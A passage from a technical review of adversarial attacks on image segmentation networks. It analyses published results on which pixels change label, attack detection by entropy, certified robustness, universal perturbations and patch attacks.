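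Qu and colleagues also tried CLEVER, a method closer to the boundary-distance formula. It uses sampled gradients to estimate how steeply a network's output can change near an image, and derives a radius from that estimate. PGD guided by these radii left 35.4 percent of VOC pixels correct, which was better than plain PGD but worse than the 30.9 percent with noise-averaged confidence. With far fewer samples, it left 41.6 percent correct, worse than plain PGD, which they attributed to inaccurate radii. The formula's denominator is evidently hard to estimate accurately enough to be useful.

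### The comparison with the confidence cut-off

Maag and Fischer ran the certified radius-guided attack on a PSPNet for VOC, then replaced its loss with their confidence cut-off loss and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The table gives the APSR.

| Perturbation budget | Certified-radius loss | Confidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Total length of 1 | 59.92% | 86.54% |
| Change of 0.004 per value (about 1/255) | 82.50% | 99.69% |

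The cut-off does not rank correct pixels by vulnerability, but it performed up to 26.62 percentage points better than a loss that does. The comparison therefore supports avoiding confidently wrong pixels rather than attacking uncertain ones first.

Later results suggest that the best order depends on the budget. In May 2026, Matyasko and colleagues varied the parameter $q$, which sets the correct-class probability at which a pixel has the most influence. They tested six fixed settings on adversarially trained networks. The table gives the probability at which the gradient peaked under the setting that left the fewest pixels correct, with the peak taken from the gradient's lower bound.

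| Network | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PIR-AT | 0.33 (4/255) | 0.50 (8/255) | 0.67 (12/255) |
| ADE20K, PIR-AT | 0.33 (4/255) | 0.50 (8/255) | 0.67 (12/255) |
| Cityscapes, DDC-AT | 0.75 (0.25/255) | 0.67 (0.5/255) | 0.67 (1/255) |

The first two rows fit the idea that a small budget can change only pixels near the boundary, while a larger one makes confident pixels worth attacking. The Cityscapes row contradicts it. Some of the differences are also tiny. On VOC at 4/255, the best setting left 88.8 percent of pixels correct, and plain cross-entropy left 89.0 percent. At 12/255 the gap was much larger, with 31.5 percent against 52.4 percent.

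The schedule that did best in validation targets confidently correct pixels early. The attack may need to start on them early because they take more steps to change label, so this result does not show that they change first.

### EroSeg

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, from January 2026, takes the opposite approach. Its attack, EroSeg, begins with pixels that the network labels correctly with a confidence below 0.8. The threshold then rises at each step $t$:

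$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\,e^{-0.8t}$$

This gives 0.91 at the first step, 0.96 at the second, 0.98 at the third and more than 0.999 at the seventh. The phase restricted to uncertain pixels is therefore very short.

On VOC with a budget of 8/255, EroSeg reduced mIoU to below 3 percent in ten steps and outperformed PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at every step count tested. EroSeg differs from these attacks in the order of the pixels, but it also weights foreground pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3. In a preliminary test in the same paper, attacking only the foreground worked better than attacking the whole image. The weighting may therefore account for some of EroSeg's advantage, particularly in mIoU, where background is only one of 21 classes.

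In the paper's tests of starting thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, performance stabilised at 0.8. If that means performance plateaued, letting in many more confident pixels from the start did not hurt performance, and the strict order matters less than the attack's design implies.

The finding that attacking pixels of confidence 1 has minimal effect is also weaker evidence than it seems. Cross-entropy has almost no gradient at these pixels, so it provides almost no guidance on how to change the image, even if a small change would be enough to change their labels. A loss based directly on the scores would provide a usable gradient and a fairer test.

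Training on EroSeg's images gave modest gains. Across two network types and two datasets, networks trained on these images with seven attack steps averaged 34.0 percent mIoU over twelve tests with CW and PGD attacks, compared with 32.7 percent for training with RP-PGD, the strongest alternative. The improvement suggests that the images are useful for training, but it does not show when each pixel changed.

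### Fragile pixels found by changing the model

*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (June 2026) starts from the principle that an adversary can more easily push uncertain pixels into a false class. Its method, QUAM-SM, searches over network weights and does not perturb the image. It treats a pixel as fragile if the resulting networks' predictions for it differ or are individually uncertain.

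The paper compares its uncertainty maps with disagreement among human experts. On photographs of the retina, each labelled by seven experts, the map of aleatoric uncertainty correlated with that disagreement at 0.80, compared with 0.62 for the best other method. On prostate scans the gap was much smaller, at 0.62 compared with 0.60. The fragile pixels are therefore often ones that people also find ambiguous, but this does not show that a small change to the image would relabel them first.

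The choice of target for the search made a large difference. In one comparison on the retinal images, the correlation for total uncertainty was 0.56 with targets that labelled everything as background or everything as foreground, and 0.70 with targets that slightly enlarged or shrank the predicted regions. A uniform target requires changes everywhere, including places where no expert would hesitate, whereas shifting an outline tests the pixels along it.

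### Pixels that cannot change

Certificates approach the question from the other side by identifying labels that no perturbation within a given budget can alter. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, build networks whose scores can change by at most $L$ times the length of the perturbation. For a correctly labelled pixel with top scores $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(2)}$, the guaranteed radius is

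$$R_z = \frac{s_{(1)} - s_{(2)}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

This resembles the boundary-distance formula, but uses one constant for the whole network instead of each pixel's gradient. The order of the guarantees therefore depends only on the score margin. Pixels can change label in a different order, because the formula gives only a minimum distance, and a pixel with a small guarantee may withstand a much larger perturbation.

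The certificate also accounts for the shared budget. A set of pixels can change label together only if their squared radii add up to no more than the squared budget. With radii of 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 and a budget of 0.1, the certificate cannot rule out a label change at any one of the three pixels. But their squared radii add up to 0.0149, more than the squared budget of 0.01, so at most two of them can change at once.

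On Cityscapes, Massena and colleagues certify that at least 81.8 percent of pixels stay correct on average under any perturbation of length 0.1. Changing every colour value of a 1024 by 1024 image by just 1/255 produces a perturbation about 70 times as long. The guarantee rules out widespread collapse at length 0.1 but does not cover the attacks discussed so far.

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) provide a statistical guarantee for larger, unmodified networks. They sample perturbations from a permitted set and estimate a range for each class score at each pixel. If one class's lowest score exceeds the highest score of every other class, they count the pixel as robust when that class is the original label and non-robust when it is not. They count all other pixels as unknown.

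With 8,000 samples, they are 99.7 percent confident that the ranges hold for at least 99.9 percent of perturbations drawn in the same way. But an attacker could search for one of the exceptions instead of drawing perturbations at random. The method shows which pixels tolerate typical perturbations from the set, while Massena and colleagues' certificate covers the worst case.

### Changing labels from a distance

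In 2019, Nakka and Salzmann found that the location of the perturbation strongly affected whether pixels changed label, which suggests that a pixel's own uncertainty does not alone decide when it changes. They perturbed only static parts of Cityscapes images, such as road and buildings, and tried to give moving objects the label of the nearest background. They then required the perturbation to stay a minimum distance from every moving object. The table gives the percentage of object pixels that took the intended label, in images of 512 by 1,024 pixels.

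| Network | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

The attack stopped once it reached 90 percent, so the highest figures are not true maxima. FCN, a simple fully convolutional network, uses mostly local evidence. PSPNet pools features over large areas, while PSANet and DANet connect distant positions directly. All four models share the same underlying image network, so their use of context is a plausible cause of the difference.

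An untargeted attack using a fixed patch in the centre of the image had a similar effect. A patch covering 2.3 percent of the area changed 60 percent of labels on PSANet, 11 percent on PSPNet and 4 percent on FCN. At 9 percent of the area, the figures were 90, 83 and 18 percent. The changed labels stayed largely within the patch on FCN but reached distant regions on the context-aware networks.

Nakka and Salzmann do not report how confident the networks were about the affected pixels, so their results don't rule out that the least certain pixels of a distant car changed first. But when the perturbation is far away, the same pixel can be easy to change in one network and nearly impossible to change in another, so its confidence alone cannot determine the order in which pixels change.

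In 2023, Maag and Fischer compared a patch attack on Cityscapes images with an attack that perturbed the same number of pixels scattered at random. They observed that, in general, the patch mainly changed labels in the upper part of the image, while the scattered perturbation mainly changed them in the lower part. Since both attacks started from the same clean images, prediction uncertainty on those images cannot explain why different regions changed.

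Context can also protect a pixel while the surrounding pixels keep their labels. EroSeg therefore spreads outward from weak pixels, but the paper reports mIoU at each step, not the positions of the changed pixels.

### The class that changed pixels take

Qu and colleagues argue that a pixel with a small certified radius can easily take any wrong label, rather than a specific one. This is partly because they compute the radius from only the highest averaged probability. A pixel with 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement has a radius of zero, and so does one with 0.5 for road and the other half spread over eighteen classes. Pavement is the obvious alternative label for the first pixel, but ranking pixels by radius does not distinguish the two cases.

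Their weighting also did not help when the attack had a target class. With a random target label and a much larger budget, it gave 95.3 percent of VOC pixels the target label, slightly below the 96.5 percent of an existing targeted attack. Nakka and Salzmann also chose the new class themselves in their experiments with distant perturbations of static regions. The weighted untargeted attacks do not specify a new class, and their published scores do not show which class the pixels changed to.

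The method of Hashemi and colleagues identifies the class a pixel changes to, but only for some pixels. To classify a pixel as non-robust, the algorithm has to find a different class whose score stays above all the others across the estimated ranges. Counting those classes over an image would show whether pixels tend to change to the same one, but the main results give only the average share of robust pixels.

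## Measurements of uncertainty after an attack

After a pixel changes label, the network may still be uncertain about the new label or may give it nearly all the probability. Reversion to the class prior usually predicts uncertainty, while a shared runner-up class predicts high confidence if the attack continues after the label changes. The most relevant measurements come from research on attack detection, which uses a network's uncertainty to tell attacked images from clean ones. These studies average uncertainty over the whole image, so conclusions about the relabelled pixels alone are partly inference.

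### Two studies of attack detection

In their 2023 detection study, Maag and Fischer compute three measures at each pixel: the entropy, the variation ratio (1 minus the highest class probability) and the probability margin. They define the margin as 1 minus the gap between the top two classes, so a high value means uncertainty. In the 2024 study, Maag and colleagues use the gap itself, so a high value means certainty. Both studies average each measure over the image and add the mean probability of each class $c$:

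$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_z p_z(c)$$

With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, 22 numbers then describe an image.

Class averages may be more useful than uncertainty measures for detecting a collapse. Suppose an image is 60 percent road, 25 percent building, 10 percent car and 5 percent person, in line with the priors, and the network assigns a probability of 0.97 to its chosen class at every pixel unless it reverts to the prior.

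| Predicted map | Mean entropy | Mean variation ratio | Mean probability of road | Mean probability of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| All road, by reversion | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| All building, with confidence | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Reversion raises entropy sixfold but barely changes the class averages, because they were already close to the prior. A confident collapse changes the class averages completely but leaves entropy unchanged, so a detector that uses only entropy would miss it. Neither study reports the class averages of attacked images, although they would show which class the predictions had shifted toward.

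The simplest detector in both studies applies a threshold to the mean entropy. Two others are trained only on clean images and flag outliers. One is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean examples, and the other fits an ellipse to them. CrossA, a logistic regression, is trained on clean images and images perturbed by one weak attack, and is then tested on other attacks. The 2024 study adds a small convolutional network that takes the entire entropy map as input.

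| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Cityscapes and VOC | Cityscapes |
| Networks | DeepLabv3+ and HRNet; DDRNet and BiSeNet for patches only | PIDNet, DDRNet, DeepLabv3+, SETR and SegFormer |
| Attacks | FGSM, I-FGSM, a prescribed scene, removal of pedestrians, a patch | The same without the patch, plus PGD, ALMA prox, DAG and removal of cars |
| CrossA's training attack | I-FGSM towards the least likely class, ε = 2 | FGSM towards the least likely class, ε = 2 |

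DAG, or dense adversary generation, keeps attacking an image until most of its pixels have changed class.

The best detection accuracy in the 2024 study, averaged over attacks and networks, was 89.36 percent. This is the share of images that a detector correctly classified as clean or attacked, using the best of 40 thresholds. A detector in use would need a threshold fixed in advance, so it would probably do somewhat worse. If half the images are attacked, flagging every image gives an accuracy of 50 percent.

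An attack that causes more pixels to be misclassified is not necessarily easier to detect. In 2023, CrossA reached 96.89 percent in detecting an attack on DeepLabv3+ that removed pedestrians and left only about 15 percent of pixels misclassified. Untargeted I-FGSM caused far more misclassification but was harder to detect.

### Confident regions under untargeted I-FGSM

Maag and Fischer found that on images attacked with untargeted I-FGSM, the network predicted only a few classes, often with low uncertainty over large connected areas. The drop in classes occurred on both datasets and with different networks. The entropy maps were dark except along segment boundaries, and the mean uncertainty was lower than for the clean image. In 2024, Maag and colleagues described the same combination of few classes, low uncertainty and poor detection on DeepLabv3+.

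According to the 2023 appendix, the fall in mean uncertainty also makes this attack detectable. This seems to conflict with the poor detection results, but both can be true. An empty road probably has a lower mean entropy than a crowded crossing even without an attack, because it has fewer object borders. The mean entropy of an attacked crossing could therefore fall well below its clean value and still be normal for an empty road, so the detector could miss the attack.

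Measurements of uncertainty after an attack are the strongest evidence against pure reversion to the class prior. A network that has lost the evidence in the image should become less certain, at least at the many pixels where it was confident before. On VOC, complete reversion would give background a probability of about 0.74 and leave an entropy of at least 0.57 nats at every pixel, even if all the remaining probability went to a single class. By comparison, a pixel with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06 nats.

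The error rates on VOC support the same conclusion. At ε = 16, untargeted I-FGSM mislabelled 80.98 percent of the pixels. Labelling every pixel as background would mislabel only about 26 percent, so at least 55 percent of all pixels must have been background pixels mislabelled as objects.

Neither study gives numbers for the mean entropy, so the size of the drop is unknown. *RADMI* (2026), which proposes a different uncertainty measure for segmentation, notes that softmax-based measures are known to be overconfident, particularly on inputs unlike the training data. This could make reversion look more certain than it should. If the scores in the four-class example were twice as large as a well-calibrated network's, the default prediction would give road a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.60, and the entropy would be 0.55 nats instead of 1.03. Even 0.55 nats is about three times the entropy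 of the confident map in the table.

Class frequency may still have influenced the attack earlier, even if entropy is low at the end. The perturbation might first weaken the evidence until the network predicts a frequent class, and then add evidence for that class. The dark entropy maps do rule out that the network has simply fallen back on its prior.

### Higher entropy after one step

FGSM leaves a different picture. In Maag and Fischer's entropy maps, the shapes of objects remain recognisable after this one-step attack, and uncertainty is high where the attack succeeded. The error rates on VOC are also much lower than with I-FGSM:

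| Budget ε | FGSM APSR | I-FGSM APSR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.81% | 56.73% |
| 8 | 17.93% | 74.94% |
| 16 | 16.67% | 80.98% |

The FGSM results fit reversion better because the relabelled areas are uncertain and the share of wrong pixels, 17 percent, stays below the 26 percent that an all-background map would produce. A larger budget does not raise that share, which is expected if the attack mostly erases objects and cannot relabel the background. But many other patterns of error would also give 17 percent. Complete reversion would give every pixel the same entropy, and the entropy map still shows shapes, so FGSM causes at most a partial reversion.

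VOC may also be an unusually mild case. In 2017, Arnab and colleagues found that FGSM at ε = 32 left a PSPNet with 27.9 percent of its clean score on VOC but only 2.5 percent on Cityscapes. Measuring entropy on the attacked Cityscapes images would be a more demanding test, because reversion predicts high uncertainty across the whole map.

A pixel can also be uncertain because it is halfway to a confident wrong label. In the earlier runner-up example, entropy rose as the probability of car passed that of road, then fell sharply over the next two steps. An attack that stopped after the first step would look like reversion from entropy alone. The class probabilities would help to distinguish them. After reversion, every pixel has much the same probabilities, including some probability for frequent classes that were never plausible there, whereas a pixel halfway through a change of label has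 most of its probability on the old class and its replacement.

### The rise and fall of uncertainty

Experiments on whole-image classifiers support this second reading. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, attacks towards the most likely wrong class raised uncertainty until the predicted label changed, then lowered it.

When only two classes have significant probability, entropy has to rise before it falls again. As the prediction changes from 0.99 for the old class to 0.99 for the new one, both probabilities pass through 0.5, so entropy rises from 0.06 nats to 0.69 and then returns to 0.06. A large attack step can skip the peak, so the measurements may not include it.

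The published curves plot uncertainty against the perturbation budget, from 1/255 to 8/255, rather than against the steps of a single attack. The result also depends on which image the attacker keeps. Attack software commonly saves an image once it fools the classifier, when it may still be close to the decision boundary. When the experimenters instead always saved the image with the lowest uncertainty, the measured uncertainty fell consistently, without the initial rise.

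Applying this pattern to segmentation is an inference. Pixels would reach their boundaries at different steps, so the average over an image would rise less than the entropy of any one pixel. If a fifth of the pixels were at the boundary with 0.69 nats and the rest had 0.06, the mean would be about 0.18. A short attack would leave many pixels near their boundaries, and a long one would push most of them past. That would explain the uncertain patches under FGSM and the dark maps under I-FGSM, but neither detection study reports the entropy at each step.

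*On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, October 2025) provides some direct evidence for the first stage. It reports attacks that tried to lower the uncertainty by pushing every pixel of a VOC image towards one class. On an adversarially trained network, some of these attacks failed to change the labels and raised the uncertainty instead, as one would expect if the perturbation had moved pixels towards the boundary but not across it. The observation comes from example images, and the attacker had chosen the class.

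### Entropy on newer networks

Detectors based on entropy have had mixed results in more recent tests. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) tests one on Cityscapes with SegFormer-B0, a small transformer. It pools attack budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and reports the AuROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one (50 percent for guessing).

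| Change to the image | AuROC of mean entropy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.7% |
| PGD, ten steps | 92.2% |
| Metzen attack | 45.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 62.1% |

The PGD result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that iterative attacks end in low entropy. The detector uses high entropy as the sign of an attack, so 92.2 percent means that predictions were usually more uncertain on attacked images than on clean ones. If PGD often produced confident uniform maps on this network, the figure should have been much lower.

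The difference may come from the network. Transformers were more resistant in the 2024 study, so ten steps may leave more of SegFormer's pixels near their boundaries. Görnhardt and colleagues also tested DeepLabv3+, the network with the dark maps, but their main results give only an AuROC of 72.5 percent for entropy, pooled across all attacks and disturbances, which does not show whether PGD lowered the network's entropy.

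The Metzen attack, from the 2017 work on universal perturbations, aims at a segmentation chosen in advance. Its AuROC of 45.0 percent means that attacked images were slightly more likely to have lower entropy than clean ones. A wrong map can therefore be confident without being uniform. The 2024 detection study found something similar for targets taken from another street scene, although the final uncertainty depended on the attack even when the target was the same. DeepLabv3+ predicted large parts of the target with confidence under PGD and a universal perturbation, while ALMA prox and DAG reproduced the target rather well but left some areas highly uncertain.

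Görnhardt and colleagues also retested the detector from the earlier work after training it on FGSM images. It did best on FGSM among the detectors that need a single pass through the network, but it generalised poorly, and its pooled AuROC was 74.8 percent.

One detector checks the output for contradictions. A network that scores each class independently might give road 0.9 and building 0.8, although the probabilities of all classes must add up to 1. The detector finds the nearest valid set of probabilities, here 0.55 and 0.45, and uses the size of the correction to detect an attack. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so they leave nothing to correct. On DeepLabv3+, this approach raised the pooled AuROC from 72.5 to 76.9 percent. Replacing the separate class scores with Hadamard codes, in which each class is a string of bits that differs from every other in half its positions, raised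 it to 80.4 percent. A softmax map can therefore show high confidence even when a different output encoding would show signs of the attack.

Entropy is no better at detecting backdoors, where an attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger in the image later produces a chosen label. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapts a defence called STRIP, which adds noise to an image and uses unusually low entropy as a sign that a trigger is forcing the prediction. The entropy distributions for 250 clean and 250 poisoned images overlapped heavily. Backdoors are not perturbation attacks in the sense used here, but the result is another reason not to treat low entropy as a sign of a forced label.

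### Pure colour and Hello Kitty

Xiao and colleagues' 2018 attacks on Cityscapes offer a rare comparison between a uniform target and a patterned one. The uniform target, a random single class, is called "pure colour" because colours in a label map stand for classes. Another target, which divides the image into 19 coloured strips with one class label each, confirms this reading. The patterned target, Hello Kitty, is a cartoon figure against a coloured background, so its label map has internal borders.

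They also mapped what they call self-entropy, which is not the entropy of a softmax output. For each pixel, they choose $K$ random patches that contain it, run the network on each patch and count the labels. If $v_c$ is the share of patches in which the pixel receives class $c$, the self-entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c v_c \log v_c$$

Self-entropy measures disagreement between views of the image and ignores the network's confidence in each one. Suppose ten patches all label a pixel as road, each with a probability of 0.51. The self-entropy is 0, although every prediction is uncertain. If five patches instead label the pixel as road and five as building, each with a probability of 0.99, the self-entropy is 0.69 nats, although every prediction is confident.

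On clean images, self-entropy was highest along object borders. Attacked images had higher self-entropy than clean ones for both the uniform target and Hello Kitty. The self-entropy maps are individual examples, not averages, so they do not establish which target caused more disagreement. A detection test based on overlapping patches, with one overlap per image and random patch sizes, had an AuROC of 91 to 96 percent for the uniform target and 88 to 98 percent for Hello Kitty, depending on the attack and the network. Predictions for the uniform target were thus about as unstable under cropping as those for Hello Kitty.

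High self-entropy is compatible with the low entropy that the detection studies measured under I-FGSM, because a network can predict one label with high confidence from the full image and another with equal confidence from a crop. The two measurements also come from different attacks, and nobody seems to have computed both on the same collapsed image.

The two targets differed more clearly under a detector that blurs the image and checks whether the labels change. Xiao and colleagues let the attacker prepare for this detector. With the Houdini attack and a blur with a standard deviation of three pixels, the detector's AuROC was still 97 percent for the uniform target but 0 percent for Hello Kitty. The Hello Kitty maps had become more stable under blurring than the clean ones.

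The detector compares the maps by mIoU, which can be low for nearly uniform maps even when few labels change. A low score is therefore not good evidence that uniform maps are inherently fragile. If 99 percent of the pixels are road before and after blurring, and the few building pixels move to entirely different positions, road has an IoU of about 98 percent and building has 0. The mean over these two classes is 49 percent, although only about 2 percent of the labels have changed.

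### Uncertainty in adversarially trained networks

If an attacker can set the uncertainty at will, its value after an attack reveals little about why the labels changed. Ledda and colleagues measure this freedom with the uncertainty span, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce for an image within the budget:

$$\text{span}(x) = H\big(f(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\big) - H\big(f(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\big)$$

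The perturbation $\delta^{\uparrow}$ pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes, and $\delta^{\downarrow}$ pushes it towards certainty.

Their theory explains why adversarial training might narrow the span. In a problem with two classes, let $z$ be the true probability of one class, and let the attacker be able to shift the predicted probability by $\beta$. Ordinary training leads to the prediction $z$, while adversarial training leads to

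$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the robust network predicts 0.82, and its entropy is 0.47 nats instead of 0.33. An attacker who wants false certainty therefore has to reduce the entropy by more. One who wants maximum uncertainty has to move the image to the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder. The proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues treat it as a guide, not a complete theory.

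Their tests on 23 robust image classifiers partly agree with it. On clean images, 21 were less confident than their accuracy warranted. After attacks designed to create false certainty, 9 became overconfident. Their ranking includes only robust classifiers, so it does not measure the benefit of robust training. Some of the classifiers were also easy to manipulate. One classifier distinguished unfamiliar kinds of object from familiar ones with an AuROC of 84.0 percent, which fell to 34.8 percent when the attacker lowered the uncertainty of the unfamiliar images.

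For segmentation, Ledda and colleagues compared a robust network with an ordinary one. They attacked both on VOC with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 and averaged the entropy over each image. To lower the uncertainty, they combined the uniform target with an attack that reinforces each pixel's current label.

| Network | Training | Mean uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | Ordinary | 2.64 nats |
| UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone | Adversarial | 0.25 nats |

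On nearly all images, the attacks on the ordinary network could either reduce the uncertainty to almost nothing or push it above 2.5 nats, out of a possible 3.04. The attacks changed the uncertainty far less on the robust network, which Croce and colleagues trained, though some images remained vulnerable. The two networks also differ in design, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

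Collapse can still occur when the span is narrow, because entropy can stay constant while one confident label replaces another, as in the all-building example. The span does limit reversion, provided the attacks came close to the true extremes. Complete reversion on VOC would require at least 0.57 nats at every pixel, so with a span of 0.25 nats at 8/255, an image whose clean mean entropy is below about 0.3 nats could not revert completely.

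## Whether the winning class is the frequent one

If reversion to the class prior determined the winning class, the same frequent class would win on most images and in every network trained on the same data. Testing this requires counting the winning classes over many images, which few segmentation studies do. The earliest evidence of this kind comes from classifiers that assign one label to a whole image.

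### Dominant labels

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for one fixed noise pattern that changes the label of most photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern does not change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that pushes the image to a decision boundary, then trims the pattern to the perturbation budget. With a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of the validation images across six networks.

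For one network, GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received under the noise. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster most arrows pointed to the same label, which they called dominant. The algorithm that generates the noise has no target class, since each step moves toward the nearest decision boundary, regardless of which class is on the other side.

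Training frequency does not explain these dominant labels well. The networks were trained on ImageNet, where most of the 1,000 classes have about 1,300 training images each. The class prior is therefore almost flat, and a network that reverted to it would favor no class by much.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest instead that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, the set of all possible images. A network labels every point in that space, including patterns no camera would record, so a class can occupy a large region without having many training images.

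A classifier with a single input feature can collapse to the rarer class. Suppose 90 percent of the training images belong to class A, and their feature values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 10 percent belong to class B, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. The most accurate classifier predicts A between about −2.7 and 2.7 and B everywhere else, so it predicts B over 73 percent of the range from −10 to 10. Adding 5 to every feature value makes it label 97 percent of the images B.

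The hypothesis remains untested, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not measure the regions. They found that the decision boundaries near different images have similar orientations. A random pattern built from the 100 most common directions changed nearly 38 percent of labels, compared with 10 percent for an unrestricted random pattern of the same length. The similar orientations help explain why one pattern works on many images, but not which label wins.

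Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, also note that untargeted universal perturbations generally push most images towards one common label. Their own experiments used targeted perturbations, which, when magnified, contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as dog and cat heads or car outlines. These perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas those made for a single image fell to chance level when shifted more than eight pixels. Noise that adds evidence for one class at many positions could plausibly spread that class over a segmentation map, though Park and colleagues tested only whole-image classifiers.

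Universal noise still works on recent networks. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) reports that one pattern cut a tissue classifier's accuracy to 12.27 percent on unseen images, but that figure is not enough to identify the winning class.

Radji (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the 2016 experiment on a small scale with VOC photographs and a VGG-11 classifier. The perturbation changed 56 percent of labels, short of the intended 80 percent, probably because Radji made it from 1,000 images instead of 10,000. A few labels were again assigned to more images than the rest. Most changes stayed within a group of related classes, such as cat and dog, which is more consistent with related classes sharing a runner-up than with all images defaulting to one class. Radji does not check whether the dominant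 labels were frequent in the training data.

*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (2021) reports that universal noise made networks classify most photographs of skin lesions as actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma, two classes with relatively few images in the dataset. The paper suggests that the imbalance itself may be responsible, because the algorithm maximises the number of changed labels, and sending every image to a rare class changes the most. For the same reason, an untargeted attack on a segmentation network changes fewer labels if it sends pixels to a frequent class.

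### Noise crafted on images with less background

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, made universal noise for segmentation networks without using labels or predictions. Their loss rewards noise that produces strong activations in many layers at once:

$$L = -\sum_{x} \log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \lVert l_i(x+\delta) \rVert_2$$

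Here $l_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $\delta$ is the noise, limited to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The excess activation corrupts the features that later layers use. An attacker can minimise this loss with no images or with photographs from the training set.

Background makes up 65.4 percent of the pixels in the 10,582 VOC training images. This estimates the class prior more directly than the 74 percent in the validation set. With this figure, complete reversion predicts a lower confidence for an all-background map, about 0.65. Mopuri and colleagues found that noise crafted on the training images damaged object features too little, so they selected 2,833 images that were each less than half background. This reduced the background share to 33.5 percent.

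They measured success by the fooling rate, which is 100 percent minus the mIoU between the clean and attacked predictions. The table gives this rate for two early fully convolutional networks (FCN) and two DeepLab networks (DL).

| Network | Random noise | Crafted without images | All training images | Images with less background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | 14.29% | 80.15% | 85.96% | 89.61% |
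| FCN-8s-VGG | 9.24% | 49.42% | 61.15% | 67.19% |
| DL-VGG | 10.66% | 55.90% | 44.82% | 66.68% |
| DL-RN101 | 8.80% | 37.06% | 58.62% | 56.61% |

Reducing the background raised the fooling rate on three of the four networks. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that the new noise fools both background and object pixels, but the fooling rate does not measure the two separately. Background is only one of the 21 classes in the mean, so extra damage to objects can raise the rate even if the noise fools no more background pixels than before. The selected images also differ in other ways, since objects cover more of each one.

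The experiment varied the attacker's data but not the networks or their training class frequencies, so it cannot show whether the class prior determines which class wins. The results show that the damage to different classes can depend on the images used to craft the noise, so a study of class frequency would have to keep those images constant.

The fooling rates are also too low for every attacked image to have collapsed into the same class. Such a collapse would leave an mIoU of at most 1/21, or 4.8 percent, and so a fooling rate of at least 95.2 percent, well above the highest value in the table. In one example image, the networks also produced very different maps under their own noise, although their clean maps were similar. If the networks had all been defaulting to their class priors, which were nearly the same, the attacked maps should have been more similar.

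### Patches and class-wise scores

Class-by-class scores can at least show which classes lose pixels. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) optimised a visible 200-by-200-pixel patch on the Cityscapes training images, always placing it at the centre. Their untargeted loss counts only pixels that the network still classifies correctly. They tracked the IoU of each class during 30 passes through the data for three sizes of PIDNet, a segmentation network.

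Road and sidewalk lost much of their IoU on the large and small networks but less on the medium one. Sky was almost unaffected, apart from some loss on the large network after pass 17, and vegetation declined little on any network. On the large network, road IoU rose slightly after pass 15 while most other classes got worse.

The slight rise in road's IoU more likely means that the network went back to classifying some lost road pixels correctly than that road, a frequent class, spread into other classes' pixels. Such a spread would lower road's IoU, because every pixel wrongly labeled road counts against it. The loss allows lost pixels to return because it ignores a pixel once the network misclassifies it.

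Shekhar and colleagues suggest that sky resists the patches because it is a simple class. Its position explains this equally well, since sky lies at the top of most street scenes, away from the central patch, and the patches mostly changed nearby labels on convolutional networks. Frequency does not explain the order of the classes well, since road covers far more training pixels than sky but lost more IoU on two of the networks.

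SegFormer, the only transformer in the study, behaved differently. In one example, it labeled sky and vegetation far from the patch as building. Building is a common class in Cityscapes, but road is more common and did not win there. The patch for PIDNet-L made the model label a large area in the middle of the road as sidewalk, as expected if sidewalk were the second-highest-scoring class for road pixels.

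### Small objects and image-wise mIoU

The usual mIoU can hide the disappearance of small objects, because it adds up each class's pixels over the whole dataset before computing the IoU. In 2024, Halmosi and colleagues compared this class-wise score with an image-wise score that computes the IoU separately for each image:

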